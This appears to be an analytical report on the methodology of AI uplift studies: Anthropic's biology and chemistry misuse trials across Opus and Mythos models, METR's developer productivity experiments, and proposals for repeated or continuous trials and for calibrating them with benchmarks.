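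Anthropic had decided that a ratio of at least 5 would mean significant additional risk and a ratio of at most 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. But the control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25%, so even perfect scores in the AI-assisted group would have given a ratio of only 4. If better search tools raise the control group's scores over time, the highest possible ratio falls further, which can make a limit set as a ratio harder to reach.

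None of the later results can extend the Opus 4 series, because the task changed from planning to writing a protocol, the participants were now PhD-level biologists, and Anthropic reported the average number of critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

If Anthropic assigned people to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 at random, the two groups can be compared, because both had the same task and the same three days. Participants with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than the internet-only group's, but claims only that they were better on average than the Opus 4.6 protocols. The best protocol from each model's group had two critical failures.

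Opus 4.5's result isn't comparable with the others, although Anthropic reports them together, because its users had an extra day and it had its own control group. The newer Opus 4.6 appears to have done worse, averaging 6.6 critical failures against 5.6 for Opus 4.5. If individual results had a standard deviation of 2.5 failures (an invented figure), the difference between the averages of two groups of ten would have a standard error of 1.1, so chance alone could explain the gap.

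The Mythos Preview trial had 28 human participants, though summaries sometimes report 33 PhD-level biologists by counting five AI agents that worked alone. Summaries also sometimes give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet, but the card's text doesn't state these scores, so the critical failures are the firmer result. The scores imply an uplift ratio of about 1.7, below the 1.97 for Opus 4.5 against its own controls. Mythos Preview therefore looks better than Opus 4.5 on critical failures but worse on uplift ratio.

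The first catastrophic-scenario trial tested individual biologists and used outside graders. The second, under the same name, tested teams of non-experts, who rated their own uplift. Anthropic included an internet-only group of non-experts in its chemistry tests of Mythos 5 and reported significant uplift, but gave no figure that could be compared with later models.

The crop-disease exercise is the most consistent part of the recent series, since Anthropic repeated the same task in the same format. Pairing biologists with AI experts also makes changes in AI literacy matter less, because every team includes someone who already knows how to use the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise compares generalists with specialists when both have it. Graders could only estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and for the teams using Mythos 5 they put it at 40 to 95 working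 days.

Five or six teams are also too few to show a trend. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would still take the top two of six places by chance a fifth of the time. Specialists' slight lead in the next exercise is therefore no evidence that Mythos 5.1 helps generalists less than Mythos 5 did.

Ratings of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are easier to compare when they come from the same expert than when they come from different people, although an expert's standards may rise as models improve. According to Anthropic, the biologists who tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5.

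Counting critical failures can reveal progress long before anyone succeeds. Suppose, as a simplification, that a protocol is equally likely to fail at each of the 18 points and that the failures are independent. An average of 6.6 failures per protocol then implies that 0.03% of protocols have none, and an average of 4.3 implies 0.7%. The share is 15% at 1.8 failures, the level Anthropic set as notable, and 40% at 0.9. A series that recorded only complete successes would stay near zero for several models and then rise suddenly.

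### Developers who won't work without AI

In an experiment using data from February to June 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed this. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects.

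METR (2026) describes how a randomized study design broke down as developers came to rely on AI. As before, each developer submitted real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

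Randomisation can't correct for developers holding back tasks, because it happens only after a task is submitted. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half (invented figures), for an average of 35%. If the developer holds back two-fifths of the second kind, the measured average falls to 29%, and if they hold back all of them, it falls to 10%.

| METR's estimates | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
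|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the second study's results are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, and calls them only very weak evidence of its size. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time on a task hard to measure.

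The returning developers come closest to a fair comparison over time. The estimate moved 37 percentage points in AI's favour between the first result, for all 16 developers, and the second, for the ten who came back. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that change would run from about 7 to 67 points. But this group is also selected, because it includes only people who were still willing to do some work without AI.

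Comparing the whole second sample with the first would have shown a smaller change, because most of the second study's participants were new and gained less. Weighted by the number of developers, the second study's average time saving is about 6%, which is 25 percentage points better than the first study's result. That improvement is about a third smaller than the one among returning developers.

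*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how much the missing tasks and developers could change METR's estimate. It estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large benefits. The author presents this as a sensitivity analysis, not a best guess. It suggests that selection could hide a benefit about three times as large as the one METR measured.

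Researchers choose the tasks in misuse trials, so participants can't hold any back, but people can still refuse to take part. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, the people who use it best may be the least willing to spend eight weeks without it. A trial would then recruit people who gain less from AI, and measured uplift could fall even as AI became more useful.

METR is considering fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but expects that more developers would then refuse. In misuse trials, researchers could compare a new model with an older one, so that nobody has to give up AI. That comparison doesn't measure uplift over pre-AI tools, which researchers would have to take from earlier trials.

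AI also changes which tasks people attempt. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ when people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. An attacker might choose a more ambitious attack because AI makes it seem possible, and a trial with a fixed task would not measure that.

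Surveys are quick enough to repeat monthly but are poor substitutes for trials. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which had spent more than two months examining the company, treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The staff had put little effort into their answers, and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

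### Keeping one model and one kind of user fixed

If users, models and baselines all change between two trials, researchers can't tell what caused a change in uplift. Keeping an old model available lets them separate users' learning from model improvements. In the example below, researchers recruit new participants each year under the same eligibility rules and give them the same task.

| Success rate (all figures invented) | People recruited in 2026 | People recruited in 2027 |
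|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 8% |
| Old model, unchanged | 11% | 17% |
| Newest model | – | 23% |

Uplift from the old model rises from 6 points to 9, although the model is the same. The extra 3 points come from changes in users and their other tools, probably including better AI skills. The newest model adds another 6 points. If researchers hadn't retested the old model, they would see only a rise from 6 points to 15, and might credit all of it to better models. If they had also reused the 2026 control group to save money, they would report an uplift of 18 points.

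Such a design requires developers to keep old versions available for years. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving the whole system, including its safety filters, explicit version numbers, and providing access through secure research environments so that a company doesn't have to release a sensitive version publicly. Researchers can also use an open-weight model and keep a copy that nobody else can change, but it may be too weak to represent the models attackers prefer.

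Each repeat of the trial should use new participants who are similar to the original ones, because the original participants would have learned from the first trial. Similar people will get harder to recruit, since students with little experience of AI were easy to find in 2023 but may be very unusual in 2027. Researchers could keep recruiting such students so that results stay comparable over time, but they would also need a second group that reflects current users.

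The main difficulty is sample size. Repeated trials of the usual size can reveal a large jump in uplift, but not a gradual increase. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI in both of two trials, and each trial has 75 people per group, about as many as Hong and colleagues had. If 10% of the AI group succeed in the first trial, about 30% would have to succeed in the second for an 80% chance of detecting that uplift had changed. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with the same probability would take almost 1,000 people per group.

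### Trials every six months, or all the time

Righetti explains in his account for METR that such trials take too long to fit companies' release schedules. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The laboratory trial he helped run took four people more than a year to set up and carry out, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes large trials about twice a year, and more often later, with quicker tests for the models released in between.

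The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. At that price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, though later ones should be cheaper because researchers could reuse tasks and procedures. He thinks people who can run the operation well are scarcer than money.

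Righetti says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there, which is true if everyone in the AI group can use every model, as in his trial. But to measure each model's uplift separately, researchers would need a separate group for each model, and most of the cost of recruiting and supervising participants would rise with the number of groups.

Six months may also be too long. RAND's hacking trial ended in January 2026, and by April AI agents could solve the harder challenges that almost none of its participants had completed. Infobae reported that METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). If that is right, six months now brings about as much progress as a year did then. The estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders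 can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting and observe how people perform as new models appear. At 20 recruits a month (an invented figure), it would take almost eight months to match the 153 people in his trial, and the result would average over several models. Using only the last two months of data would make the result more current but leave only 40 people.

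Researchers running a continuous trial should keep assigning some recruits to the internet-only group and compare them with AI users who joined at the same time. Otherwise the AI group would contain more of the later recruits, who may be better at using AI and have better search tools. Researchers could also keep a third group on the old model, but this would make each group even smaller.

Regular trials work as a safeguard only if a company can act on a bad result, so Righetti limits his proposal to releases that the company can meaningfully reverse. For an open-weight model, the trial has to come before the release, however long it takes.

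### Using benchmarks between trials

Righetti's plan depends on quick tests to cover the months between trials. Researchers would run a benchmark on every model, use trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and predict the uplift of models that no trial has tested. This is a sensible use of benchmarks, but learning the relationship takes many trials.

Suppose a model that scores 45% on a benchmark gives users 5 points of uplift, and one that scores 55% gives them 9 points (invented figures). A straight line through the two results predicts 13 points for a model that scores 65%. If each trial's uplift has a standard error of 5 points, the prediction has a standard error of about 11, even if the relationship is linear. The line would also shift as users got better at applying the model's knowledge.

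Anthropic's results offer a small test of whether benchmark scores track uplift. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both measures improved: the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 48% to 57%, and critical failures in the protocol trial fell from 6.6 to 4.3. But Mythos 5 scored 56% on the same test, even though Anthropic concluded from all its chemical and biological evaluations that the model was significantly more capable than Mythos Preview. Once scores on a benchmark stop rising, they can't be used to predict further gains in uplift.

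Benchmark scores can also change for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on one long virology task partly because its shorter answers left out small steps that earned marks. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but they are as large as many gaps between successive models. Anyone comparing scores over time should run the old and new versions of a test side by side, as Anthropic did here.

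AI agents working alone may be a better guide than multiple-choice questions, because they can attempt the same task as the people in a trial. In the Mythos Preview trial, the five agent runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for biologists using the model. If agents and assisted people had similar results across several models, agent runs could give an early and much cheaper estimate of how assisted people would do. One trial with five agent runs isn't enough to establish that pattern. Neither agent runs nor multiple-choice questions cover physical work, and Epoch AI thinks addressing doubts about it will probably require physical trials with people.

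Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trial results with forecasts and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than a trial can answer it. Forecasters could predict each trial's result before it starts, as they did for the laboratory trial, and the uplift from models due in the next six months. Later trials would then show how far to trust the forecasts that companies had to use in the meantime.
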